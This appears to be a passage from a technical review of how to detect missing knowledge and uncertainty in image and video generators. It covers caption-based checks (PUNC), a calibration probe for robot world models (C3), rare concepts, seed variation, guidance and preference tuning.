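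PUNC may therefore be detecting a style of writing as well as missing knowledge. When LLaVA-NeXT wrote the captions as well as the prompts, the ROUGE-L AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.69 on microscope prompts and from 0.89 to 0.65 on satellite prompts. One of its microscope captions repeats a whole sentence of the prompt. A shared style could explain the drop by making OOD prompts look better matched, but LLaVA-NeXT could also be a worse captioner. A useful control would be to have Molmo caption the real microscope and satellite images and compare those captions with the same prompts. If recall were low there too, low recall would be weak evidence about the image generators.

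Prompt length may also matter. PixArt-Σ accepts 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the other three models accept 77. A model that receives only the start of a long description will leave out the rest, whatever it has learned. These omissions would lower recall on long familiar prompts and shrink the gap that PUNC uses. On textures, PixArt-Σ had an AUROC of 0.84 with ROUGE-L, and the other three scored between 0.46 and 0.51.

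### Does a missing element mean missing knowledge?

Franchi and colleagues tested their use of recall and precision by dividing the AUROC of BERTScore recall by that of BERTScore precision. Recall was better at detecting unfamiliar subjects, with ratios of 2.25 for microscope prompts, 1.65 for satellite prompts and 1.12 for textures. Precision was better at detecting prompts with spelling errors (0.45) and vague prompts (0.06). These results fit their interpretation, but the vague prompts are a poor test of it.

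The vague prompts have the form "An image of" followed by an ImageNet class, as in "An image of a goldfish". If the caption has 100 words, this five-word prompt can match at most five of them, so ROUGE-1 precision can't exceed 0.05. A detailed prompt can score much higher. ROUGE precision separated the vague prompts from the detailed ones with an AUROC of 1.00, but it would do so with almost any picture.

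BERTScore precision reached only 0.59 on the same prompts, and even this figure is doubtful. The published BERTScore precision results for Molmo and another captioner, Llama 3.2, match to two decimal places for every image model on every set of vague or altered prompts. Results from two different captioners are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

Even a perfect comparison of concepts would sometimes assign the wrong kind of uncertainty. Franchi and colleagues classify the typo "fis" as aleatoric, but if the model draws a fist instead of the intended fish, recall falls. Substitution causes the opposite problem. If a model draws a house cat when asked for a lion, the lion is missing and the cat is an extra, so both recall and precision are zero. PUNC would then report a vague prompt as well as missing knowledge, although the prompt was clear.

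The thorny dolphin is harder to classify. If the picture shows a smooth dolphin, low recall doesn't distinguish a model that has never learned to draw thorns from one that fails to use what it has learned.

PUNC also scores only one picture. If a model draws a lion for half its seeds, the score depends on which seed the user gets. Averaging over several seeds would give a better estimate of how often the model is wrong, but would reduce the amount of computation the method saves.

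### When the captioner doesn't know the concept either

In a separate test, Franchi and colleagues used Molmo to detect whether a named politician appeared in each generated picture. They first checked its accuracy on photographs from the web. It identified King Charles III without a mistake, but recognised Kishida Fumio in only 33% of his photographs. It recognised Olaf Scholz in every photograph of him, but 45% of the photographs it identified as Scholz showed someone else.

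Molmo nevertheless identified Kishida in 88% of SDXL's pictures and 62% of PixArt-Σ's. It thus identified him far more often in generated pictures than in real photographs, so the result can't establish whether the image models had learned his face. They may have produced a generic Japanese politician who matched Molmo's equally rough representation of Kishida. Franchi and colleagues use Kishida elsewhere in the paper as their example of a subject that PixArt-Σ hasn't learned.

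Image generators and captioners can share the same gaps, because both learn largely from captioned pictures on the web, and a subject that is rare for one is likely to be rare for the other. A captioner that lacks the concept can reject a correct picture or accept a wrong one. It is more likely to accept a picture if it is told what the picture should show, and in PUNC's formula it receives the prompt along with the image. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), which uses captions to study the visual style of generators, deliberately withholds the prompt.

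The published examples suggest that Molmo wasn't just repeating the prompt. SDXS generated a picture from a prompt about a tissue sample under a microscope, and Molmo described it as colourful rocks or crystals. LLaVA-NeXT described it as an abstract photograph that might show cells, and Llama 3.2 as an abstract composition. A low match score here could mean either that SDXS had drawn rocks or that Molmo couldn't recognise tissue.

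The results depend a good deal on the captioner. With BERTScore recall on microscope prompts, the average AUROC was 0.89 for Molmo, 0.75 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.63 for Llama 3.2. On textures, Llama 3.2 was the best of the three at 0.69. Franchi and colleagues also averaged the scores from Molmo, LLaVA and a fourth captioner, Qwen. For PixArt-Σ, this raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91 on textures and from 0.92 to 0.94 on satellite prompts. Averaging helps when captioners make different mistakes, but it can't make up for a concept missing from all of them.

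One could also discard captions that the captioner is uncertain about. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, found that confident answers from vision-language models draw more on the image than uncertain ones, and used this to improve uncertainty estimates for individual words. But *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data* (2026) reports that hallucinations can occur even when a model appears highly confident. The filter would therefore keep a caption in which the captioner confidently called tissue a pile of rocks.

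### Training a probe to predict accuracy

Robot recordings are a more exact reference than a prompt because they show what happened after each action. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* uses such recordings to train C3, in which a video model predicts future frames from a starting frame and a series of robot actions. A second network, the probe, receives the activity of the video model's second-to-last layer, the action and the current noise level. Esmati and colleagues' probes suggest that such activity can contain information about errors.

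For each number in the compressed video, the probe outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. Several numbers describe each small patch of a frame, so C3 can locate errors in a frame, whereas S-QUBED gives one score for a whole prompt. The confidence is the estimated probability that the predicted number x̂ is close enough to the true number x*:

y = 1 if |x̂ − x*| ≤ ε, and y = 0 otherwise

A prediction of 0.55 for a true value of 0.40 counts as accurate at ε = 0.2 but not at ε = 0.1. One version of C3 uses a fixed ε, another sorts errors into ranges, and a third takes ε as an input so that users can choose how strict to be.

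The probe trains on a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence. If the prediction is accurate with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. If 70% of similar predictions are accurate, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7, 0.25 for a confidence of 0.5, and 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

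The absolute difference |q − y| lacks this property. If the true probability is 0.7, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42 and a confidence of 1 has only 0.30, so training would push the probe to exaggerate its confidence. Cross-entropy, a common training loss based on logarithms, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. The researchers tried both and found almost no difference in calibration.

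Each of the probe's training examples uses the rescaled error from a single denoising step, which saves the computing needed to generate a complete video. The rescaling is exact for that step, but a finished clip also contains errors from earlier steps. Training the probe does not change the video model.

The paper also proves that C3 is calibrated if the probe reaches the best possible solution. It says that convergence is guaranteed under fairly weak conditions, citing results about common training algorithms. Those results generally show only that training approaches a point where small changes no longer help. That point may not be the best solution, so calibration has to be tested.

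*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* shows the probe's confidence as a colour map. The researchers encode plain red, green and blue clips with the video model's own encoder, blend the resulting compressed codes according to the probe's confidence, and run the blend through the normal decoder. According to the project page, blue marks areas that are probably accurate, green marks areas that are probably inaccurate, and red marks areas where the probe is uncertain. In a typical map, the background is blue, while the robot arm and the object it handles are red. The inside of a cabinet turns red as the door opens, because the starting frame didn't show it.

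### Calibration on robot recordings

The researchers tested C3 on two collections of robot recordings. Bridge shows one type of robot arm in 24 environments from a fixed camera. DROID has a different arm, three camera views and a wider range of tasks. The tests used recordings that the model had not trained on, 110 from Bridge and 83 from DROID.

The main measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that were accurate:

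ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 80% of predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 92% of them are correct, while the other 20% have a confidence of 0.5 and 60% of them are correct. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.044. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

On DROID, C3 had an ECE of 0.073 and an MCE of 0.174. For Bridge, the paper gives 0.0998 and 0.171 in its discussion of OOD scenes, but it is unclear whether these figures are for OOD scenes or ordinary ones. When C3 was miscalibrated, it was mostly underconfident. Predictions were accurate more often than the probe estimated in the middle range of confidence and when ε was very small.

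Good average calibration can hide bad estimates for the parts of a frame that matter most. For example, a frame might have 900 background patches, 95% of them accurate, and 100 patches around the gripped object, 45% of them accurate. If the probe gave every patch a confidence of 0.9, the ECE would be zero, because 900 of the 1,000 patches are accurate, but the probe would be badly overconfident about the object. The heatmaps show that C3 distinguishes objects from background, but the published ECE doesn't measure how well calibrated it is on each.

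The correlation between confidence and error is a better test of whether the probe finds the inaccurate areas. On Bridge it was −0.37 for the version with a fixed ε and −0.17 for the version with an adjustable one, which had a correlation of −0.15 on DROID. These are in the right direction but fairly weak. For the version that sorts errors into ranges, the correlation was positive, so higher confidence went with larger errors. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of large errors to learn from, and the correlation became −0.13 when they left out the ranges for large errors.

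They also compared C3 with the variance between several videos from the same model. They call this an approximate ensemble, but it is really seed spread, since there is only one trained model. Its correlation with error was 0.42, compared with −0.36 for C3 (the signs differ because seed spread measures uncertainty and C3 measures confidence). Seed spread was therefore slightly better at finding errors, but it requires generating several videos, while C3 gives a probability from a single video.

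Calibration also depends on how the model generates video. With diffusion forcing, which lets each frame have its own noise level, the ECE rose to 0.33 and the MCE to 0.55, and the probe was much too cautious. The researchers suspect the cause is that the model feeds earlier outputs into later ones, but they leave a full analysis to future work. The result matters for world models, which often generate video this way.

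### Tests in unfamiliar scenes

For the OOD tests, the researchers recorded a real robot in a toy kitchen like those in Bridge. They made the scenes visibly different from the training data in five ways: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects, and objects attached to the gripper, such as a towel or soft toys. They recorded ten runs of each kind, 50 in all, and had the video model predict each run from the robot's actions.

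The paper reports only a very small drop in calibration, and the heatmaps mark the right areas in the examples. Encouragingly, when the video model recoloured a scene with unusual lighting to look more like its training data, the heatmap marked the recoloured areas as uncertain. But the paper doesn't report how well C3's confidence separates OOD scenes from ordinary ones, which the AUROC measures for PUNC.

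Most of the changes also affected how the scene looked more than how it behaved. The researchers chose light attachments for the gripper to keep the robot's motion nearly the same. These tests don't include a change in the physics, such as Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, and C3 might miss one.

A proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because it rewards accurate confidence only on average over the training data. Suppose that 95% of training predictions with a certain pattern of internal activity were accurate. The probe learns to give that pattern a confidence of 0.95. If a slippery floor that wasn't in the training data looks like an ordinary one, the video model may produce the same pattern, and the probe will still output 0.95 even though the block doesn't end up where the model predicted. Since the probe works from the video model's internal activity, it also can't recover evidence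 missing from that activity.

### What each kind of check requires

PUNC needs a prompt whose content a captioner can recognise. It doesn't need access to the image model's weights or training data, so it can work on commercial products. But it checks only what the caption mentions. A caption such as "a ball rolls across a table" fits a clip in which the ball moves at twice the correct speed. PUNC also needs the finished picture, and Ramos, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond the Noise* that this is computationally demanding when a system generates many candidates and keeps the best. They use the model's latent representations instead.

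C3 can detect a ball in the wrong place without anyone describing the error, but it needs access to the model's internal activity and thousands of recordings with known actions. It also needs a single true future to compare with, which an open-ended text prompt doesn't have. Even for robots, low confidence doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge. The researchers note that one starting frame doesn't show an object's mass or friction, and giving the model earlier frames as well could remove some of this uncertainty.

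Other methods fall between these two. *DreamTrue* (2026) improves a robot world model with a reward model, a network trained to judge videos, and releases annotations of defects in 44,900 generated videos. The reward model can score a clip without a recording of the true outcome. The paper warns that it may reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong, especially when something blocks the view. *Learning to Be Uncertain* trains a world model so that its uncertainty grows the further ahead it predicts. The method uses an ensemble, so it combines trained uncertainty with comparison between models.

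Retraining C3's probe on recordings from a new setting should make its confidence more reliable there. But those recordings could also train the video model, and the setting would then no longer be unfamiliar. For a scene that nobody has recorded, C3's confidence is still an extrapolation from recorded scenes.

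## Whether rare content makes outputs vary or makes them uniformly wrong

Comparing outputs across seeds reveals only errors that vary, so its usefulness depends on how a model handles a rare subject. The outputs might show several different wrong things, as in Mei and colleagues' lion example, or the same wrong thing every time, or they might be right on some seeds and wrong on others. Many studies of rare concepts report little beyond the share of correct outputs, which can't distinguish these patterns.

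### Rare classes in Stable Diffusion

Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of how accurately a model generates rare and common classes, in *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*. They estimated how common each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes was by counting its name and synonyms in the captions of LAION-2B, a subset of LAION-5B with about two billion images. They then generated 100 images per class with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and checked whether each showed the right class, using a classifier that correctly classifies 88% of real ImageNet test photographs. The last column of the table gives the results of SeedSelect, their method for choosing the starting noise.

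| Caption mentions | Number of classes | Correct, ordinary seeds | Correct, SeedSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 235 | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 509 | 94.5% | 95.8% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 256 | 52.2% | 76.1% |

SeedSelect raised the share of correct images from 26.9% with ordinary seeds to 68.8% for 7,070 rare species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs.

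The figure of about half for rare ImageNet classes fits two different situations. Every rare class might come out right on about half the seeds, or half the classes might always come out right and the other half always wrong. Samuel and colleagues favour an explanation of the first kind. They think training pairs a common subject with noise from most of the space of possible starting points, but a rare subject with noise from only a small part of it, so most seeds are unfamiliar for a rare prompt. However, they also write that some classes consistently fail and that errors are frequent when a closely related subject is common in the training data, which sounds more like substitution. A list of the wrong classes the classifier named would help settle the question, but they report only the share of right answers.

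SeedSelect is weaker evidence for their explanation than its name suggests, because it optimises the noise instead of choosing the best of many random seeds. It generates an image from one random noise sample, compares it with a few reference photographs of the subject, and adjusts the noise by gradient descent until the match stops improving. The noise contains as many numbers as the compressed image, so it can carry a lot of information about the photographs. For instance, running a deterministic sampler backwards from a real photograph gives starting noise from which the model can roughly rebuild that photograph, even if its subject is rare. The 76.1% therefore shows that suitable noise exists, but not that a user would come across it by chance. Still, SeedSelect's images were about as diverse as the ordinary model's, and they were poor for subjects with only a few training examples, so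 what the model has learned does seem to matter.

### Newer image models

The seed still matters in later models. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows that Stable Diffusion 3.0, like the much older version 1.4, can produce a good image from one seed and a visibly worse one from another for the same prompt, though this comparison isn't specifically about rare subjects. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) tested rare prompts, using 50 seeds for each of 20 prompts, but it reports the average score, which doesn't show whether the failures were concentrated in particular seeds or particular prompts.

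*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes failures on rare concepts to a "common knowledge bias" towards the ordinary version of an object, which would make different seeds fail in similar ways. The examples from Ni and colleagues vary more. If the three common failures they show for "a zebra striped rock" were equally likely, the entropy across seeds would be 1.58 bits.

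Some variation comes from outside the image model. R2F, an earlier method for rare concepts, uses the language model GPT-4o to suggest more common stand-ins for the rare words. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's suggestions differ from one request to the next, which causes significant variation in the images. Measuring variation across seeds in a product that rewrites prompts therefore requires keeping the rewritten prompt fixed.

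### Words the model doesn't recognise

The most informative evidence about words with almost no training examples comes from the commercial generator Midjourney. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) wrote 130 short prompts, including Finnish and Tagalog words, made-up names, misspellings and web addresses. They looked for prompts that were absent or rare in a searchable index of 5.8 billion image-caption pairs. This tests rarity only indirectly, because Midjourney's training data isn't public.

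Simonen and colleagues found that unrelated prompts often produced nearly the same picture when the seed was fixed. They call such a picture a default image and identified ten, including a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The same prompt with a different seed gave a different default image, which shared some motifs with the first, though a viewer might not connect the two. Among 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made, mostly with random seeds, they found 4,715 groups of similar images from dissimilar prompts, but none of the ten default images.

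The outputs are similar across prompts but vary with the seed. This supports Mei and colleagues' argument for short prompts, although the outputs cover a fairly narrow range of portraits, birds, clouds and dreamlike landscapes. It also suggests comparing prompts with the same seed, which is a more specific test than comparing seeds. If the Finnish word for ham and an invented name produce the same portrait from the same seed, neither word has had much effect. The seed comparison was small and the researchers judged it by eye, so it needs repeating with the variation measured.

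Longer prompts behave differently because the familiar words largely determine the picture. Simonen and colleagues replaced "raven" with the invented word "Greagoft" in a prompt for a woman with a black raven on her head, and the picture changed only slightly. The 48 people who saw it alongside the original prompt gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for a picture made from an unaltered prompt. The model used the context to fill in something plausible for the unknown word, and it might well produce the same thing with several different seeds.

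### Subjects with a few examples

A small number of training images can make a model's outputs less varied. *PoGDiff* (2025) fine-tuned models on photographs of people, with two to 30 images per person. In its examples with five to seven images, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the right person but with little variety. With 30 images, the faces were still correct and their expressions were nearly identical. CBDM, a competing training method, produced more varied pictures, but they were consistently of the wrong person. In these examples, low variety would correctly suggest that Stable Diffusion had learned the person's face, but it would also partly reflect how few photographs the model was trained on.

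Low variety can also accompany errors. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and Welfert (2025) trained diffusion models on datasets in which a few classes have many images and most have few. The models' images of rare classes were less varied and of lower quality, and they included features of common classes. The network's representations of rare and common classes overlapped. Both the imbalance and the small number of images contributed to this, so a model may learn less from 100 pictures of an animal when other animals in the dataset have a million each. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) reports a similar loss of variety. For some classes, such as pretzels and oranges, a standard model's images had nothing to do with the label.

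These results suggest that the variation in outputs probably doesn't rise or fall steadily as content gets rarer. Midjourney produced different pictures on different seeds when given short prompts it didn't recognise, while models with only a few examples of a subject tended to produce the same outputs repeatedly. The models and measures differ too much to show how rare content must be before outputs change from repetitive to varied.

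### Concepts that generators suppress or exaggerate

Most of these studies begin with a list of rare subjects. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a search for whatever generators leave out. The researchers took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B and had Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky each generate an image from every caption.

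An image-recognition network, DINOv2, turned the real and generated images into features. A sparse autoencoder then expressed each image's features as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary of 32,000. The idea is that each entry should correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a bird feeder. For each concept k, Bohacek and colleagues compared how strongly the two sets of images activated it:

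δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Equal averages give 0.5. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1, which requires a difference of about −2.2, and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. Rare concepts generally differed more between real and generated images, especially the suppressed ones. "Rare" means that few of the 10,000 real images activated the concept, which is only a rough guide to its frequency in training. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may not capture the rarest concepts. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since white space on documents is common.

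The results show that errors tend to leave out rare content, but not how consistent these omissions are across seeds. The average falls by the same amount whether a bird feeder is missing on every seed for half the captions or on half the seeds for every caption.

The concept differences of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Comparing the two Stable Diffusion versions would therefore miss many gaps that a comparison with PixArt could reveal.

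### Blends of separate groups

A diffusion model can also blend separate groups of training examples, called modes, into something that occurs in none of them. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studies such cases. Its simplest experiment used single numbers instead of images. A model trained on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3 generated 100 million more, and a small share of these fell in the gaps between the clusters, where there had been no training data.

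The cause lies in what the denoiser has to learn. Suppose the only possible originals are 1 and 2, equally common, and the model receives a noisy number x. If the noise has standard deviation s, the best prediction of the original is

1 + 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1.5) / s²))

With heavy noise, s = 0.5, the predictions for x = 1.45 and x = 1.55 are about 1.45 and 1.55. With light noise, s = 0.1, they are about 1.01 and 1.99. Late in sampling, when the noise is light, the ideal prediction therefore jumps from one group to the other within a tiny interval of x. Neural networks learn a smoother curve, so a number near the middle gets a prediction near the middle and can stay there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact function, the blends disappeared.

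The model blended only neighbouring groups, and moving two groups further apart made blends between them rarer. More training data also made blends rarer, which links blending to missing data. But the three groups were equally common, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to one rare group among common ones.

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images that each contained at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. About 5% of the generated images had two of the same shape. The researchers suggest that the same process explains hands with extra fingers, which also appeared when they trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands.

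Only some seeds therefore produce blends. If 5% of images were faulty, ten seeds would produce no faulty image about 60% of the time, so a small test of seed spread would often miss the problem. Aithal and colleagues instead look for signs of a blend within a single run. In runs that end in a blend, the model's prediction of the finished image is still changing at a stage when it has settled in other runs. Filtering out runs with this instability removed 95% of the faulty shape images and kept 95% of the good ones. For hands, the figures were 80% and 81%.

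Later work has mostly tried to reduce the blends. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) finds that the deterministic DDIM sampler can get stuck midway between two groups, while the fresh noise in DDPM helps push the sample out. The choice of sampler can therefore change the rate of these errors without changing what the model has learned. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) targets the overly smooth predictions between groups. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) uses guidance to reduce blends, but notes that some are desirable because models can combine attributes that never appeared together in training. A thorny dolphin is one such combination, so suppressing every blend could make correct pictures of rare combinations harder to get.

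### Objects that vanish or change within a clip

Very little evidence links inconsistency within a clip to rare content. *ViBe* (Rawte, Jain and colleagues, 2025) labelled 3,782 faulty clips from ten text-to-video models, with categories that include vanishing subjects and wrong numbers of objects. The prompts were captions from MS COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, so these faults don't require a rare subject. *ViBe* doesn't address whether they are more frequent with rare subjects.

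*Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides physical errors by the probability the model gives them. For example, a ball may jump across the frame even though the model gives continuous motion a higher probability, or it may bounce higher each time because the model gives that motion a high probability. The jump would probably appear on only some seeds, while the growing bounce would probably recur across seeds.

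Zheng and colleagues raised the video model Wan 2.2's score on Physics-IQ, a benchmark of physical realism, from 26.3 to 27.9 by steering it towards outputs to which it assigned higher probability. Guidance from a separate model of the physical world left the score almost unchanged, and combining the two methods raised it to 28.4. The video model therefore assigned low probability to some of its errors, but the small gains leave most errors unexplained. The study didn't compare rare subjects with common ones.

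In Kang and colleagues' tests, a blue ball turned into a square, which is still the clearest link between an unfamiliar combination and a change of shape. This result is not evidence about objects that vanish.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The most direct test would be to train several copies of a model on the same data, except that each copy would get a different number of examples of one concept, such as 0, 10, 100 or 1,000. Researchers would then generate many images of the concept from each copy and record the share that are correct and how much the images vary across seeds.

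They would need both measurements because seed spread doesn't fall steadily as a model learns. Suppose the wrong outputs either all show the same animal or divide evenly among four animals. The entropy across seeds, in bits, would be:

| Share of correct outputs | One wrong animal | Four wrong animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
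| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With a single substitute animal, the outputs vary most when the model is right half the time. With four substitutes, the entropy rises slightly when the correct animal first starts to appear. Testing at only one level of training data could therefore be misleading.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) describe a similar experiment to find how many images a model needs before it can imitate a person or an artist. They rejected it because they estimated that the search for a single concept with 100,000 available images would cost about $10 million. Instead, they compared people and artists who already appeared at different frequencies in the training data of three versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated 1,000 images for each person or artist, using five prompts with 200 seeds each, and measured how closely these resembled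 the training images.

Resemblance rose sharply once the training set had between 234 and 527 images of a person's face, or between 112 and 241 images in an artistic style, depending on the model and the group. Below these thresholds, the faces were wrong on nearly every seed. Celebrities with roughly 170 training images typically averaged similarity scores of 0.01 to 0.04, while the highest scores were about 0.5. If a correct face scores 0.5 and a wrong one zero, an average of 0.01 means one image in 50 was correct. The failures were much more uniform than Samuel and colleagues' 52.2% suggests. The two results are compatible, because a class with fewer than 10,000 caption mentions can still have thousands of training images.

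Verma and colleagues didn't measure whether the wrong faces resembled one another. Comparing the 200 faces generated from each prompt would test this without any new training. The image counts would need to be checked for alternative spellings of each name, however. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, with a fairly good likeness despite only 172 images, until the researchers found another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton".

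Several controlled studies cover parts of the experiment:

- *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) covers the case of zero examples. It leaves out one combination, such as a blue circle, while keeping other circles and other blue shapes, then counts how often the combination appears in 1,024 generated images.
- *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) varies the size of the dataset and the balance of concepts. Accuracy on attributes and spatial relations stayed above 90% even when some cases were much rarer than others, while counting suffered when data was scarce. With more crowded scenes and only 10,000 training images, attributes and spatial relations got worse too. These are measurements of correctness, not of variety.
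- Berry and colleagues' test of DECU used similar numbers of images per class, but it measured disagreement between the members of an ensemble.

A full experiment would also have to control the variety of the added images. In *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025), fine-tuning on less varied images of a concept made that concept more likely to crowd out the other in two-concept prompts. Ten nearly identical photographs could therefore have a different effect from ten varied ones. The experiment should keep the sampler, guidance scale and total amount of training data the same.

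The cost could be lower than Verma and colleagues estimate. A single training run of a smaller model could test many invented concepts, each with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples. Further runs could change the number of examples for each concept, so that an easily drawn concept would not distort the result.

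## What else changes the variety of outputs

Seed spread depends on what a model has learned, but also on the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, later rounds of training and the measuring method. Some of these other factors can halve it.

### Prompt detail and automatic rewriting

A vague prompt allows more correct pictures than a detailed one. Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling*, compared prompts of 250 to 450 words with versions cut to the first sentence or the first three, generating images from six seeds for each. In every model they tested, including SD3.5-Large and Qwen-Image, the Vendi score fell as the prompt got longer, quickly at first and then more slowly. Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2025), in *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*,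 also found that diversity levels off.

Ruan and colleagues explain the fall with a short proof. If X is the picture, c the short prompt and u the added detail, then

H(X | c, u) = H(X | c) − I(X; u | c)

Adding detail to a prompt can't raise the entropy of the outputs on average over the details someone might add, because mutual information is never negative, but a particular detail can raise it. Suppose "a pet" gives a dog 90% of the time and each of four exotic animals 2.5% of the time, an entropy of 0.67 bits. If "an unusual pet" gives the four exotic animals equally often, the entropy is 2 bits. A request for something unusual can therefore produce very varied outputs even from a model that has learned the subject well.

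The proof also doesn't explain why, with long prompts, the pictures Ruan and colleagues studied became more alike even in features that the prompt left open, such as hairstyles and backgrounds.

Rewriting the prompt automatically can increase variety if each image gets its own rewritten version. If n equally likely rewrites produce equally varied but non-overlapping sets of images, the entropy rises by log₂ n bits, so four rewrites add 2 bits without any change to the image model. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model expand short captions in many different ways, the generated images were more varied than real photographs matching the captions, but they also fell outside the range of real images more often. Variety also depends on the rewriting method. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared five methods, and on one set of prompts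 the average distance between images ranged from 0.16 to 0.20.

### Guidance

*Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as approximately equivalent to sampling from a sharpened distribution. With w as the guidance scale, this is

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^w

where p(c | x) is the model's implicit estimate of how well picture x fits prompt c. Raising that estimate to a power exaggerates small preferences. Suppose a model has learned cats and dogs equally well but has never seen a lion, and "a lion" fits a cat slightly better than a dog, in a ratio of 3 to 2. Without guidance, 60% of seeds give a cat and the entropy is 0.97 bits. At a scale of 7.5 the ratio becomes 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1. Now 95% of seeds give a cat, and the entropy is 0.27 bits. The model still can't draw a lion, but by seed spread alone it would appear to have learned most of what it lacked.

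Zhang and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small experiment with points on a plane. The training data formed four clusters labelled white cat, black cat, white dog and black dog, and the model was trained only on these full labels. When prompted with "cat", it should have produced points from both cat clusters, with a Vendi score of 1.82. The score was 1.43 without guidance and 1.03 at a guidance scale of 3, where the points were nearly identical and lay in a region with hardly any training data. The KL divergence, which measures mismatch with the correct distribution and is zero for a perfect match, rose from 1.20 without guidance to 23.78 with it.

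Guidance may not hide every kind of ignorance. If the model doesn't respond to an invented word at all, its predictions with and without the prompt are the same, so guidance leaves them unchanged at any scale. Guidance should then reduce the variety for familiar prompts but not for the invented word, which would make the gap easier to detect. Guidance is more likely to hide the model's ignorance when a prompt pulls weakly towards a substitute, like the lion.

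*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that raising the guidance scale from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered both recall and the Vendi score. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance reduces variety in the overall picture when applied early in sampling, and in fine detail when applied late. Two experiments with the same average scale can therefore differ in how varied their outputs are.

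### Tuning on human preferences

Many developers tune a finished model to produce pictures that people like. They usually train a reward model on human choices between pictures, then adjust the generator to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, give the ideal result of this process:

tuned probability of x ∝ original probability of x × exp(reward of x / β)

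where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two kinds of picture are equally common, one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other, and β is 0.02. After tuning, the preferred kind is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as common, and the entropy has dropped from 1 bit to 0.06.

The formula only changes how often the original model's outputs occur, so a lion with zero probability before tuning still has zero afterwards. But if the original model drew a lion on 2% of seeds and a cat on the rest, the same difference in reward would raise the share of lions to 75%. The entropy would rise from 0.14 to 0.81 bits, although the model had seen no new pictures of lions. Real tuning doesn't follow the formula exactly, but the example shows that tuning can raise or lower spread and accuracy without filling a gap in the data.

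In Liu and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a standard tuning method called GRPO cut the Vendi score from 72.7 to 36.2. DreamSim diversity, which measures how different the pictures look, fell from 0.647 to 0.376. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised the Vendi score only to 39.1.

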